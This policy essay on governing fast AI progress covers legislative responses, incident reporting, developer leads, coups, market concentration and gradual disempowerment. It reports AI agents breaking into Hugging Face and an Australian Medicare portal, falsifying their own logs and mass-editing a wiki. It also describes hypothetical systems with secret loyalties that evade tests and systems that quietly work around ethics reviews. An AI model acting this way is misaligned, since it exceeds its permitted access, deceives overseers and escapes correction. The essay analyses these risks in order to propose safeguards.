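Congress had known about the Hugging Face break-in since July, but most of its new activity on AI followed a week in September when current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI spoke publicly about existential risk. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reports that two senators, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, pressed for a vote on their bill to create a federal testing programme. The senators wrote that the recent incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about what AI agents could do to computer systems. The timing suggests that the break-in alone did not prompt most of this activity, and that insiders had to persuade politicians of what it meant.

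Other leaders drew the opposite conclusion from the same events. President Trump called the danger a "hoax", and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would give China the lead. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no bill with enough support to pass. Several senators told Roll Call that Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch that day. The House was about to recess for six weeks, until after the election.

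Later that month, leading companies signed the voluntary White House accord. By early December, none of the major bills on frontier AI had become law. Solender observes that cooperation between the parties now usually follows a crisis, and cites the laws on infrastructure, semiconductors and guns that Congress passed after the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol. Few of these laws directly addressed either event, which suggests that a crisis makes it easier to pass proposals that someone has already drafted.

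Australia went further, although its prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer apologised to members of parliament in October. On 10 November the government announced plans for an AI safety regulator. The regulator could penalise companies that refuse independent checks or fail to report cybersecurity incidents quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review, including one to consider reforming the criminal law.

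The break-in at Hugging Face was much more extensive than the one in Australia, so severity does not explain the difference. The Australian government was the victim, learned about the breach late, and was already planning AI laws. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026) reported in September that those laws would start in 2027 and might make breach reporting mandatory. It is still unclear who would test models and investigate incidents. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people able to do this.

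### How much time a delay uses up

A year of delay matters more when AI is improving faster. To express a delay in months of progress at the old pace, multiply its length by the change in pace:

months at the old pace = calendar months × (new pace / old pace)

If progress runs at twice its former pace, an 18-month start-up period for a new law allows as much progress as 36 months did at the old pace. At 1.3 or 3 times the old pace, the other figures METR thought possible for Anthropic, it would allow about 23 or 54 months' worth. These estimates assume the new pace stays constant. If it began at twice the old pace and doubled every year, as it might in an intelligence explosion, the 18 months would allow about 63 months' worth.

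The start-up period is only part of the delay. Suppose an incident reveals a danger that was two years away at the old pace. At double the pace, it is one year away. A legislature that takes six months to pass a law, and then allows 18 months before it applies, will be a year late. If a draft already existed, the legislature might pass it in three months and have the reporting duties apply a month later, which would leave eight months to use what the reports revealed. (The numbers are again invented.)

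This arithmetic applies to what developers can build, not to how fast everyone else can adapt. If the deployment-led view is right, employers and hospitals may reasonably need 18 months to learn a new rule, and could comply hastily if given less time. A single law can therefore impose duties on a few large developers within weeks and on thousands of users much later.

### Preparing before a warning arrives

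A government can do much of the slow work before anything happens. A small team could prepare the following within a few months:

1. **A reporting channel.** Give developers a telephone number and a secure address that trained staff monitor day and night. Each report should state what the AI system did, whether it is still running and who else is affected. Staff should confirm receipt within an hour and send anything involving a loss of control to the AI safety office at once, without waiting for technical confirmation.
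2. **Drafted powers.** Write the emergency order or bill now. It might require a developer to preserve its records, admit investigators and suspend one specified use of a model for 14 days, with review by a court. An expiry date makes such a draft easier to accept for people who doubt it will ever be necessary.
3. **Named decision-makers.** Choose one official who can issue the order, a deputy for nights and holidays, and the person who informs the head of government. List outside experts who have already agreed to help and already have security clearance.
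4. **Rehearsals.** Twice a year, send a realistic report through the channel without telling the staff when it will come. Record how long each step takes, fix the slowest one and repeat the exercise.

The Medicare emails provide a baseline for such a rehearsal. Almost 36 hours passed before someone read the message, and it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. A good target would be an hour to read the message and a day to inform the senior officials. The rehearsal should include a developer, since that is where most of the delay occurred.

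An organisation can have a response plan and still be unable to carry it out. When Australia's national audit office, ANAO, audited how two agencies manage cyber incidents, it noted that 82% of government entities said they had an incident response plan. One of the two agencies, Services Australia, accepted ten recommendations for improvement. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. This settles in advance that the emergency services will handle such incidents, but it doesn't supply people who can tell whether a model is out of control.

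The reporting channel needs different staff for each route. Wide deployment will bring thousands of reports from customers and businesses, which staff will mainly need to sort and search for patterns. Automated research may bring five or ten reports a year from a handful of companies, and investigators will mainly need to reach the evidence before anyone alters or deletes it.

### False alarms, habituation and rushed laws

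Serious incidents are rare, so most alerts will be false even if the staff are good at their work. Suppose an office receives 1,000 reports a year, of which five are serious. Its screening catches four of the five and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, or about 50. Only four of the roughly 54 alerts, about 7%, are real. An office can detect this problem by recording how many alerts are confirmed on investigation. It should respond by adding a quick second check, such as a call to the developer's security team, and keep emergency orders for cases that pass it. A stricter threshold for the first alert would also reduce false alarms, but might miss some of the four serious reports.

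Habituation is harder to see because nothing dramatic happens. People read about a tenth rogue agent with less interest than the first, even if the tenth is more dangerous. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI's agents took over a German-language wiki and made more than 15,000 edits. The company decided not to disclose this because the episode was "similar to the ones we'd shared". It later said it was past time to set standards for disclosure. The signs are slower responses to incidents of the same severity, and staff closing files because the case resembles an old one. A gradual rise in severity is easier to notice if people who don't know the earlier ratings rate each incident on a fixed scale.

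A legislature in a hurry tends to write its law around the last incident. After the Medicare breach, a law might require companies to report any intrusion into a government database. That would have covered the portal but not Hugging Face, a private company, or an agent that takes over part of its own developer's network. Definitions are too narrow when they repeat details of one event that had little to do with the danger. Before a vote, officials can check how many of OpenAI's 19 published incidents the draft would cover, along with a few invented ones in which no outsider is harmed.

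The Australian review suggested a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models' harmful conduct. A company that fears prosecution for the incident itself has a reason to look less hard for incidents and to describe those it finds as ordinary software faults. Lawmakers can weaken that incentive by punishing concealment much more heavily than incidents that the company finds and reports quickly.

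## Preventing one developer from gaining decisive power

Stix and colleagues point out that a developer could make its AI far more capable through better software alone, without the new data centres and chip orders that outsiders watch for. If it also kept its best system internal, the public might first learn of an intelligence explosion from what the developer did with the results. The developer might dominate its market, disable its rivals or, in the extreme case, take power from an elected government.

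The research-led view gives the most reason to worry that one developer could gain decisive power. On the deployment-led view, a better system brings its developer power only as people adopt it, which gives competitors, courts and voters years to respond.

### How a research lead could become power

The argument has four steps. First, some months before anyone else, one developer builds a system that can do most AI research. Second, the developer uses the system for its own research, which then goes faster than its rivals', so its lead grows. Third, the developer needs fewer and fewer people, because it can run as many copies of the system as its chips allow. Finally, whoever controls the system uses the advantage against competitors or the state.

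The third step removes an old safeguard. Anyone who wanted to misuse a large company or an army needed the cooperation of thousands of people, who could refuse, resign or talk to a journalist. Staff at AI companies showed some of that independence when they signed the July letter on pacing AI development. AI workers would provide no such check unless someone trained them to. Stix and colleagues note that a company could even train its systems not to strike.

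The result could take very different forms. A company might have a large market lead that lets it charge high prices and buy smaller firms, while courts, tax inspectors and customers still constrain it. A small group might control the company, for instance if the chief executive and a few engineers had a system that the board knew little about. A government might take over the company, openly or through contracts and pressure, and its leader might then depend much less on parliament and the civil service. People might also lose control of the AI systems altogether.

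Stix and colleagues describe how the last of these could look like success for a long time. A company tells a system to improve AI research, and the system cuts the cost of training to a third. The company then gives it more chips and more freedom. The system learns that ethics reviews, lawyers and changes of plan slow it down and that quietly working around them gets results, and each success reinforces the habit. By the time anyone objects, copies of the system may run most of the company and help to train their own successors.

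A remedy for one of these outcomes can make another more likely. Close government control of a developer makes it harder for the chief executive to misuse the AI, but easier for a president to do so. Dividing authority among several executives offers little protection if the AI obeys none of them. The dangers can also combine, because plotters with few human helpers would have to trust their AI with much of the power and would have few people to check it.

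### How a lead grows

Suppose a developer is six months ahead of its only rival when its AI begins to speed up research, and it then advances at three times the old pace. The rival continues at the old pace and takes six months to reach the point where the leader's speedup began. In those six months, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in 6 × 3 = 18 months at the old pace. The capability gap, measured in months of progress at the old pace, has grown from 6 to 18, though the rival is still six months behind by the calendar.

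If the rival's AI now triples its pace too, the gap stays at 18 months, but a self-reinforcing loop would keep widening it. If the leader's pace tripled again at the six-month mark, to nine times the old pace, the leader would make 54 months of old-pace progress in the next six months while the rival made 18. The gap would then be 54 months, though the calendar lead would still be six months.

Stix and colleagues give a similar example, in which AI triples the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency from threefold to ninefold. A ninefold gain equals two years of progress at the old rate, so the pace doubles rather than triples, and a six-month lead would grow to 12 months.

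The example assumes that the leader never runs short of chips and that the rival learns nothing from it. Small changes to those assumptions have large effects:

| Change to the example | Months until the rival reaches the starting point | Gap then, in months of old-pace progress |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 18 |
| A shortage of chips returns the leader to the old pace after two months | 6 | 10 |
| Distillation and new recruits double the rival's pace | 3 | 9 |
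| Someone releases an open-weight model as good as the leader's first system after one month | 1 | 3 |

In distillation, a rival sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers, which is much cheaper than discovering the same abilities by experiment. Staff who change employers also carry ideas with them. An open-weight model helps most because the rival can use it at once, but the rival still needs chips to run it. With a tenth of the leader's chips, a rival could run only about a tenth as many AI researchers.

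### How closely followers trail

We can measure how long others take to catch up by looking at open-weight models, because their release dates are public and anyone can test them. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each major open model's score on an index of AI ability and counted the days since a publicly available closed model first reached that score. On 3 December, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

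Open models fall a day further behind every day until the next release, so a comparison made on launch day understates their usual lag. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. Still, several leading open models since 2024 have launched roughly two to six months behind, with no clear trend. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind and DeepSeek-R1 was 130.

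On Epoch AI's own index, the lag averaged four months between January and May 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that it had widened slightly since October 2025. The gap in ability was about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart, so a short lag can still mean a substantial difference in ability.

A slight widening is less than one would expect if only the leaders had sped up. A follower that was three months behind in October 2025 and kept to the old pace while the frontier moved twice as fast would have been about eight months behind by December 2026. Even if the frontier had sped up only 1.4 times, METR's lower figure for all developers together, the lag would have reached about six months. Followers as a group must therefore have sped up too, which is good evidence against the assumption that rivals would keep to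 the old pace while the leader pulled away.

The lag is longer in some areas that matter for power. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open model in October was six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported in August that the UK's AI Security Institute had put that lag at four to seven months. Open models were also about seven months behind on a test of assembling furniture from photographs, which few developers are likely to have trained for. General indexes may therefore make followers look closer to the frontier than they are.

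All these comparisons count from the date the leader releases a model. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If the leader used a system internally for three months before releasing it, a follower measured as 93 days behind would be about six months behind. The figures also leave out the leader's closest rivals, other companies with closed models. To find the true lead, an inspector would have to test the best internal systems of at least the top two developers, on the same tests and in the same month.

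Secrecy would also weaken most of the ways rivals catch up. They could not distil a system without being able to query it. Departing staff would still spread ideas, but they would have less to tell if AI did most of the research and few people understood it. The close race of 2026 is therefore reassuring about developers that sell their best models, but much less so about one that stops selling them.

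Governments can also widen the gap. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation. Reuters reported in November that one American official considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, stopping distillation would keep some dangerous abilities from careless people, but it would also remove one of the main checks on whoever leads.

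### Which kind of explosion concentrates power most

How far one company could monopolise an intelligence explosion depends partly on how many people and firms the explosion requires. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of the research organisation Forethought distinguish explosions by what AI improves. In a software explosion, AI improves only software, including algorithms and training data. In an AI-technology explosion, it also designs better chips. In a full-stack explosion, it also automates chip production, along with the factories, robots and power supply that this requires.

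One developer could carry out a software explosion in months with the chips it already has, and outsiders might see little of it. The other two kinds of explosion would involve many more parties. One driven by better chips would depend on the few factories that can make them, most of them in Taiwan, and on machines from the Netherlands. A full-stack explosion would need mines, power stations and builders in many places, so several governments could bargain over it or refuse to take part. Forethought therefore expects a software explosion to concentrate power the most.

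Whether compute is a bottleneck therefore also affects how concentrated power becomes. If experiments need many more chips, as Erdil and Barnett believe, a developer cannot get far without suppliers and customers, so power stays more widely spread. But the three types can follow one another. A company that gained a large lead through software might then be able to offer chip factories terms that no rival could match.

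### AI-enabled coups

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, gives the fullest account of how AI could help someone seize a state. A coup has normally needed the support, or at least the inaction, of many soldiers and officials. The paper describes three ways advanced AI could make that support unnecessary, even in an established democracy.

A head of government or a general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that leader. The leader would not have to break any law at the start, because each replacement can look like an ordinary gain in efficiency. A human officer might refuse an order to arrest members of parliament, but an AI system built simply to follow orders would carry it out.

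The leaders of an AI project could also train systems with secret loyalties. Such a system behaves normally in every test but serves a particular person when it matters. It could pass a military's security checks and act only after the military depended on it. If such a system also trains its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them, and after a few generations the original plotters might be the only people who know where the loyalty came from.

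Finally, a few insiders could have exclusive access to AI capabilities in hacking, weapons design, strategy or persuasion. Stix and colleagues imagine a company that gives unrestricted use of its next system only to an executive and a few trusted researchers, perhaps because it fears leaks. The group begins with legitimate work and gradually starts using the system for its own ends. Corporate abuse usually needs intermediaries and leaves a paper trail, but this group could plan, write and hack with hardly anyone else involved. It might then hack automated weapons or disrupt communications so that nobody could organise resistance in time.

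### Does capability bring political or military power?

The weakest step in the argument is the one from a better AI system to control of a country. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes very different possible outcomes. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) After a large enough intelligence explosion, the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice. But little might change, because progress runs into bottlenecks, competitors soon catch up and existing governments cope.

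A large capability lead gives a developer decisive power only if its system is also capable enough in absolute terms. Eighteen months of progress at the old pace is about the gap between the November 2024 version of GPT-4o and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. Someone who had GPT-5.5 while everyone else had GPT-4o would have a profitable business and perhaps some success as a hacker, but could not overthrow a government.

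If the advantage has to pass through factories, the calendar lead is what matters. When a new weapon takes two years to build, a rival six months behind has ample time to reach the capability level at which the leader designed it. Hacking and strategy are different because the leader can act within days, and its success depends on how far its attack exceeds the other side's defence at that moment, so the 18-month gap matters instead. The danger is therefore greatest where AI can act through computers alone.

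Computers alone do not control most armies, so a hacker could cut a battalion's communications but could not make its soldiers seize parliament. Two of the three routes that Davidson and colleagues describe require a state to put AI in charge of weapons or government offices first. A state can therefore avoid much of the risk by automating these slowly and buying from several suppliers. The third route, exclusive access, depends less on such automation, but a company that tried it would still have offices, bank accounts and data centres within some government's reach, so police could arrest its executives and the grid operator could cut its power.

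Governments still have more power than AI developers. Anthropic agreed to cooperate with officials to get the US export controls on its models lifted. For now, this suggests that a developer is unlikely to defy the state and that a government is more likely to control the developer.

The most plausible path to decisive power is through a government's dependence on one developer. Stix and colleagues describe how a government might come to rely on one company's AI for intelligence analysis, military planning and cyber defence, through contracts that each made sense at the time. After some years the government could no longer punish the company without weakening itself, and officials might rely on the company's systems for advice about the company. This could happen without an intelligence explosion or criminal intent if the company kept its lead and the government kept buying the best product.

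A full coup needs several uncertain steps to succeed in turn. As an invented example, if each of the four steps from a research lead to a seizure of power had a 30% chance once the previous one had happened, the chance of all four would be about 0.8%. That is small, but a permanent dictatorship is bad enough to justify precautions that impose little burden, and several such precautions exist.

### What could prevent it

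The easiest precaution is to divide authority. A developer could require two people who do not report to each other to approve any request to run a frontier system without its usual safeguards, or to give someone an unusually large amount of compute. The rule has to apply to the chief executive too, as in the stricter standard that Anthropic recommends for the whole industry.

Logs make such a rule enforceable. A developer would record who used each internal system, for what, and with which safeguards turned off. It should immediately send a copy to someone outside the group that uses the system, such as an auditor. OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their own records during the Hugging Face break-in, and a person plotting to gain power would have at least as much reason to do the same.

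Davidson and colleagues also want developers to share frontier systems with several independent parties, so that no one group has abilities that everybody else lacks. A company could do this without releasing its weights, by letting auditors, a legislature's technical staff and certain defenders use the same version its own researchers use, on the company's servers and with limits on what they may do. If a president's office uses a system to draft orders, a court or a parliamentary committee should have one good enough to examine them.

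Rules against secret loyalties are harder to enforce. They would forbid any system from secretly serving the private interests of a person or organisation, and require every system to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally. But testing the finished model may miss a violation. If a hidden loyalty appears in one prompt in a million, 10,000 random test prompts have only about a 1% chance of finding it. Inspectors would do better to watch the training process: who can change the data and code, whether a second person reviews each change, and whether an independent team gets a similar model from the same recipe. They should also inspect the AI systems that do the training, since these could introduce a loyalty without human help.

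Outside oversight can reveal whether a company follows such rules, through the reports and inspections that laws on internal deployment might require. Rival developers provide another check because they have the expertise to notice wrongdoing and a reason to expose it.

| Remedy | Where it helps most | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Divided authority | A small group inside the company | Those who must approve a request owe their jobs to the person making it |
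| Logged access | Insiders, and AI systems that act without permission | The people or systems under suspicion can edit the logs |
| Shared access | Insiders or officials with a system that nobody else has | More users mean more chances of theft and misuse |
| Rules against secret loyalties | Plotters who tamper with training | The loyalty stays hidden until the system is in use |
| Outside oversight | Company leaders who evade their own rules | The government in charge of oversight is the one seeking power |
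| Rival developers | A company or government without equals | Rivals fall too far behind, or cut corners to keep up |

Dividing authority and keeping copies of logs outside the company should come first, because a developer could do both within months without revealing its methods to competitors. Meanwhile, governments can set rules for their own use of AI. The most important are that automated weapons must refuse illegal orders and that no single official may control all of them. Even people who think an intelligence explosion is unlikely have reason to want these rules.

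### One national project or several competitors

Some people would go further and merge the leading developers into a single project run or closely overseen by the US government. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines how this would affect racing, security and the concentration of power. It tentatively concludes that merging would probably do more harm than good, but argues more firmly that nobody should feel sure either way.

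The case for merging begins with racing. Companies that fear being overtaken have a reason to skimp on safety, and a single project would have no domestic competitor to fear. Each separate project is also another chance for something to go wrong. If four developers each had a 5% chance of losing control of a system, and their failures were independent, the chance that at least one did so would be

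1 − 0.95^4 ≈ 18.5%

A single project as careful as any of the four would have a 5% risk. Even with three times that risk, it would be safer than all four together. The true advantage of a single project would be smaller, because developers use similar methods and so their failures are not independent.

But a merged project might be less careful, because competition also gives companies reasons to publish safety research and scrutinise one another. Regulation can restrain the worst of the racing without a merger. China might respond by merging its own developers and speeding up. Forethought points out that a larger American lead would leave more time to slow down at a dangerous moment, but if Washington had justified the project as a way to beat China, pausing would be politically harder however large the lead was. The project might also be slower, since one big organisation tends to have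 more bureaucracy and fewer new ideas.

The effect of a merger on security is just as unclear. Guards would have fewer sites and systems to protect, and could use the government's best methods. But a single project holding all the most valuable AI would attract heavier attacks, and perhaps earlier ones. A merger would probably do more to stop criminals and small states than to stop China, which would have more reason to steal the model and has the resources to keep trying. The government could also require strong security from several companies without merging them.

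A single project and a group of competing companies differ most clearly in how much power one developer could gain. The project would have no equally capable competitor to expose it and no commercial need to sell its best system to anyone. It would also be closer to the government than several companies could be, partly because there is only one president to deal with. Its designers could reduce these risks by letting many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them, and by forbidding the project itself to lobby, advertise or invest in the media. But a government could reverse these policies. Competing companies have a more durable reason to offer access, because they would lose customers if they didn't.

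Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* argues for a different kind of merger, in which several countries build AGI together. The joint project would have a monopoly, in law or in practice, and its rules would make it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship. Countries outside the project would also benefit from it, so they would have less reason to steal its models or race against it. This addresses the main weakness of a national project. But the leading country would have to give up its advantage just as it was becoming most valuable, so agreement is unlikely unless negotiations start early.

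For now, several competitors under common safety rules are better than one merged project. The evidence of 2026 suggests that followers can stay within months of the leader, so competition still limits the leader's power, and a merger would be hard to undo if it went wrong. This judgement should change if one developer's lead, counting internal models, grew well beyond six months. Competition would then no longer protect anyone, and a government would have to choose between sharing the leader's system more widely and supervising it much more closely. Sharing is better if thieves and criminals could do only limited harm with the system. If they could do catastrophic harm, close supervision is safer, provided that courts and the legislature can inspect the project without the president's permission.

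## Preventing concentration of wealth and control as AI spreads

A coup or a runaway research lead would require a system that nobody else has. Power could also concentrate through millions of ordinary decisions to buy widely available AI. A hospital, a bank and a tax office might each choose the best product available, and ten years later find that they all depend on the same two suppliers. On the deployment-led view, this is the more likely way for a few people to gain control.

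### How ordinary purchases could concentrate power

Building a leading model costs billions of dollars, while serving one more customer costs little, so the largest supplier can spread its costs over the most sales. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) expect these economies of scale to push the market towards fewer companies. They also examine the risk of market tipping, where the leading company attracts customers and money that extend its lead until rivals give up. Another risk they examine is vertical integration, where one company owns several stages of production. A company that rents out chips, sells a model that runs on them and owns the office software in which people use the model can disadvantage a rival at every stage.

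Customer data could matter most for personal agents, AI systems that book, buy and choose on someone's behalf. Colville (2026) warns in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* that one company or a handful could come to control them. An agent that has handled a family's purchases for five years has records of the family's budget, illnesses and insurance that a new agent would lack. Restaurants and insurers that wanted the family's business would have to accept the terms of the company behind the agent.

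As AI takes over paid work, income moves from workers to the owners of models, chips and data centres. Ownership is far more unequal than wages, and owners can spend part of the money on lobbying and election campaigns. Governments would rely less on citizens' work and income tax, and more on taxes from a few companies. They might then care more about keeping those companies than about what voters want.

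### Who gains when AI does the work

Suppose a firm pays a worker 20 for a task that AI could do at a running cost of 2. Using AI creates a gain of 18, and the price of AI determines who gets it.

| | Price of AI | Supplier gains | User gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several competing suppliers | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| One supplier | 15 | 13 | 5 |

The worker loses the job in both cases, because any price below 20 undercuts the wage. But at a price of 15 the firm has much less to pass on to its customers, so the worker earns less while goods are hardly any cheaper. Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, call this a "double harm". They model a country that imports its AI, so the supplier's gain also leaves the country, which would keep only 5 of the 18.

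The double harm occurs only if a high price fails to save jobs. If some tasks cost only 10 to do by hand, firms won't pay 15 for AI to do them, so those workers keep their jobs, though society forgoes a gain of 8 on each task. Lehr and Restrepo (2025) conclude that an AI company should at first charge even more than its profit-maximising price if it cares about labour-market stability, but should charge close to its costs if it cares about total welfare.

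Whether a real market resembles the first row or the second depends partly on the next-best product. Suppose an open-weight model also costs 2 to run but does the task less well, so its work is worth only 14. The firm can gain 12 by using it, so the leading supplier can't charge more than 8. Switching costs have a similar effect. If the rival product is just as good, but moving to it costs the firm 6 per task in new software and training, the incumbent can again charge up to 8. A supplier with both advantages can charge 14, nearly the monopoly price, even though it has a competitor.

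That competitor also needs enough chips to serve everyone who wants to leave the incumbent, and a way to reach them that the incumbent doesn't own. To tell which case applies, a regulator should therefore look beyond the number of companies in the market to the quality of the alternatives, how hard it is to switch, rivals' access to chips, and who controls the sales channels.

Athey and Scott Morton find that a monopolist would typically combine a fee for each use with a fixed fee for access, and that a cap on one shifts its profit to the other. Suppose a regulator caps the price at 5 per task, and the supplier responds by adding an annual access fee of 1,000. From a large firm with 100 tasks a year, the supplier earns a margin of 3 per task plus the access fee, or 3 × 100 + 1,000 = 1,300, the same as it earned at a price of 15. A small firm with 50 tasks would save 15 per task, or 750, before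 the access fee. Because that is less than the fee, the small firm goes without AI.

### What the 2026 figures suggest

Once several companies can match an ability, its price falls quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks fell about 13-fold a year. The cost fell fastest, by 66% a quarter, when a model had just reached the score, and the decline slowed to 32% a quarter two years later. One explanation they offer is that the first company to reach a level charges a premium until competition removes it. If so, companies do hold monopolies on new abilities, but only briefly.

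Falling prices are weaker evidence of competition than they seem, because costs may be falling even faster. If the running cost in the example dropped from 2 to 0.2 and the price from 15 to 5, users would be much better off, but the supplier's margin would still be 96% of the price. Investors may also be subsidizing prices for now. And the price of a benchmark answer excludes the cost of the retries, checks and human approval that real work needs.

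Anthropic's accounts do not look like those of a monopolist. Fortune reported in November that the company's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times as much as a year earlier, but that it made an operating loss of $567 million. Epoch AI estimates that it spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the same quarter, almost 60% of revenue. In the monopoly example, running costs are only 13% of the price. The comparison is rough, since much of Anthropic's compute goes into research and training. A company could also charge high prices for its newest model and still show no profit, because it spent all the proceeds on the next one.

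The company had also committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing. Yet its customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. That is a good sign for competition today, but it also gives any developer with such commitments a strong reason to make leaving harder.

The best open-weight models trail the leaders by about three months, which keeps pressure on prices. According to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, even open models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less, so a company would struggle to keep a market advantage without improving its models. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, thinks open models threaten the leaders less than people suppose, because the leaders' own models are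 also getting cheaper at every level of ability. Customers benefit from lower prices whichever company cuts them.

CCIA (2026), an association of technology companies, cites sharply falling prices as proof of healthy competition and says startups capture most of the new revenue from AI applications. Its members benefit from that conclusion. Hundreds of startups can also compete with each other while all renting the same two or three models. The OECD's *Competition in the age of AI* (2026) found mixed evidence across the wider economy. Firms that adopted older, non-generative AI did not gain significant market power, but where fewer firms accounted for AI innovation, sales were also more concentrated. The evidence so far supports worrying more about control of the newest abilities, chips and sales channels than about the price of older models.

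### Gradual disempowerment, premise by premise

The loss could go well beyond high prices. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of society without any AI system or company seizing power. Their argument has six premises:

1. Economies, governments and cultures broadly serve people now, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
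2. People keep them that way through deliberate acts, such as voting and buying, and also because none of them can run without human work and thought.
3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where institutions already reward harmful behaviour, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The economy, the state and culture affect one another, since money buys political influence and political influence brings in more money.
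6. If all of them drift away from what people want, people may end up unable to command resources or shape decisions, perhaps permanently.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that institutions serve people partly because they need them. A government needs taxpayers to fund it, soldiers to defend it and officials to carry out its decisions, and all of them can refuse. If taxes on AI companies funded the government and machines did the policing, a general strike would lose most of its effect. People might still be richer than they are today. Kulveit and colleagues use the term "relative disempowerment" for cases where people stay prosperous but their share of influence shrinks.

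*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI by the token, compares such governments to states that live on oil and have little financial reason to look after their citizens. It concludes that lawmakers must pass the tax before governments lose that reason. Norway is one exception, a healthy democracy that earns a great deal from oil, but it was already a democracy when it found the oil, which supports the advice to act early.

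One objection is that voters will stay in charge. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, points out that people will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI, and that governments can redistribute the returns from automation. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that people can keep the right to vote while their votes come to matter less, if AI shapes what voters read and the winning party depends on AI companies for its budget. That may happen eventually, but voters have power now, as local opponents of data centres have found, and they can use it to pass laws that will be harder to pass later.

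Most people own very little capital, which weakens the argument that ownership will protect people because someone has to own the AI. Kulveit and colleagues also discuss the AI researcher Beren Millidge's argument that owning capital would not keep even its owners in power. An owner who cannot follow what AI managers are doing may receive the income without making any of the decisions. But shareholders already delegate to managers they barely understand, and can dismiss them when results are bad. Owners of AI would keep power as long as they could judge the results and replace the systems that produced them.

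Courts and regulators might also restrain companies, as they do now. Kulveit and colleagues answer that one institution can correct another only while it still works well, and that AI would weaken all of them for the same reason. This is their best reply, but it depends on all of them weakening at about the same time. Courts tend to change much more slowly than firms, so a country whose companies are fully automated could still have human judges.

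*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this kind for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people steadily lose power. People who are losing their income stop buying things and vote for politicians who promise to stop AI, which might well interrupt progress. But they would have to act while they still had some leverage, and a country that halted AI alone might fall behind others that didn't.

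The early premises are plausible, and the last is the least certain. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) usefully distinguishes depending on AI, or handing decisions to it for a time, from permanent disempowerment, which also requires that people have lost every realistic means of regaining their influence. Policy should therefore concentrate on preserving those means.

### An order of action

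**Measuring dependence.** *Market Share Analysis for Closed-Weight and Open-Weight AI Models* (Thomas, 2026) considers revenue, tokens, downloads and web traffic, and finds that comparable data covering the whole market are hard to get. For example, revenue misses people who run free models, and downloads don't show how much a model is used. *Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets* (Aoki, 2026) proposes a dashboard that also tracks new entrants, innovation, changes in market position, switching and access to essential inputs. A government could start by asking every hospital, bank and public agency which model each critical service uses and how many weeks it would take to replace that model. It would also need to ask their software vendors, because the survey will understate dependence if ten vendors rent the same model without telling their customers.

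To keep the option of switching AI suppliers, public agencies can sign contracts that require suppliers to hand over data, instructions and logs in a form that a competitor can use. Each year, an agency should also run part of its work on a second model to test whether it can switch. One agency's success doesn't show that all agencies could switch together, because a rival with enough chips to serve one may not have enough for a hundred at once. A choice of suppliers also doesn't reduce dependence on AI itself. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how organisations that run at the speed of AI need still more AI to keep up, until nobody can remove it from essential services without risking collapse. Critical services therefore also need some staff who can do the work without AI.

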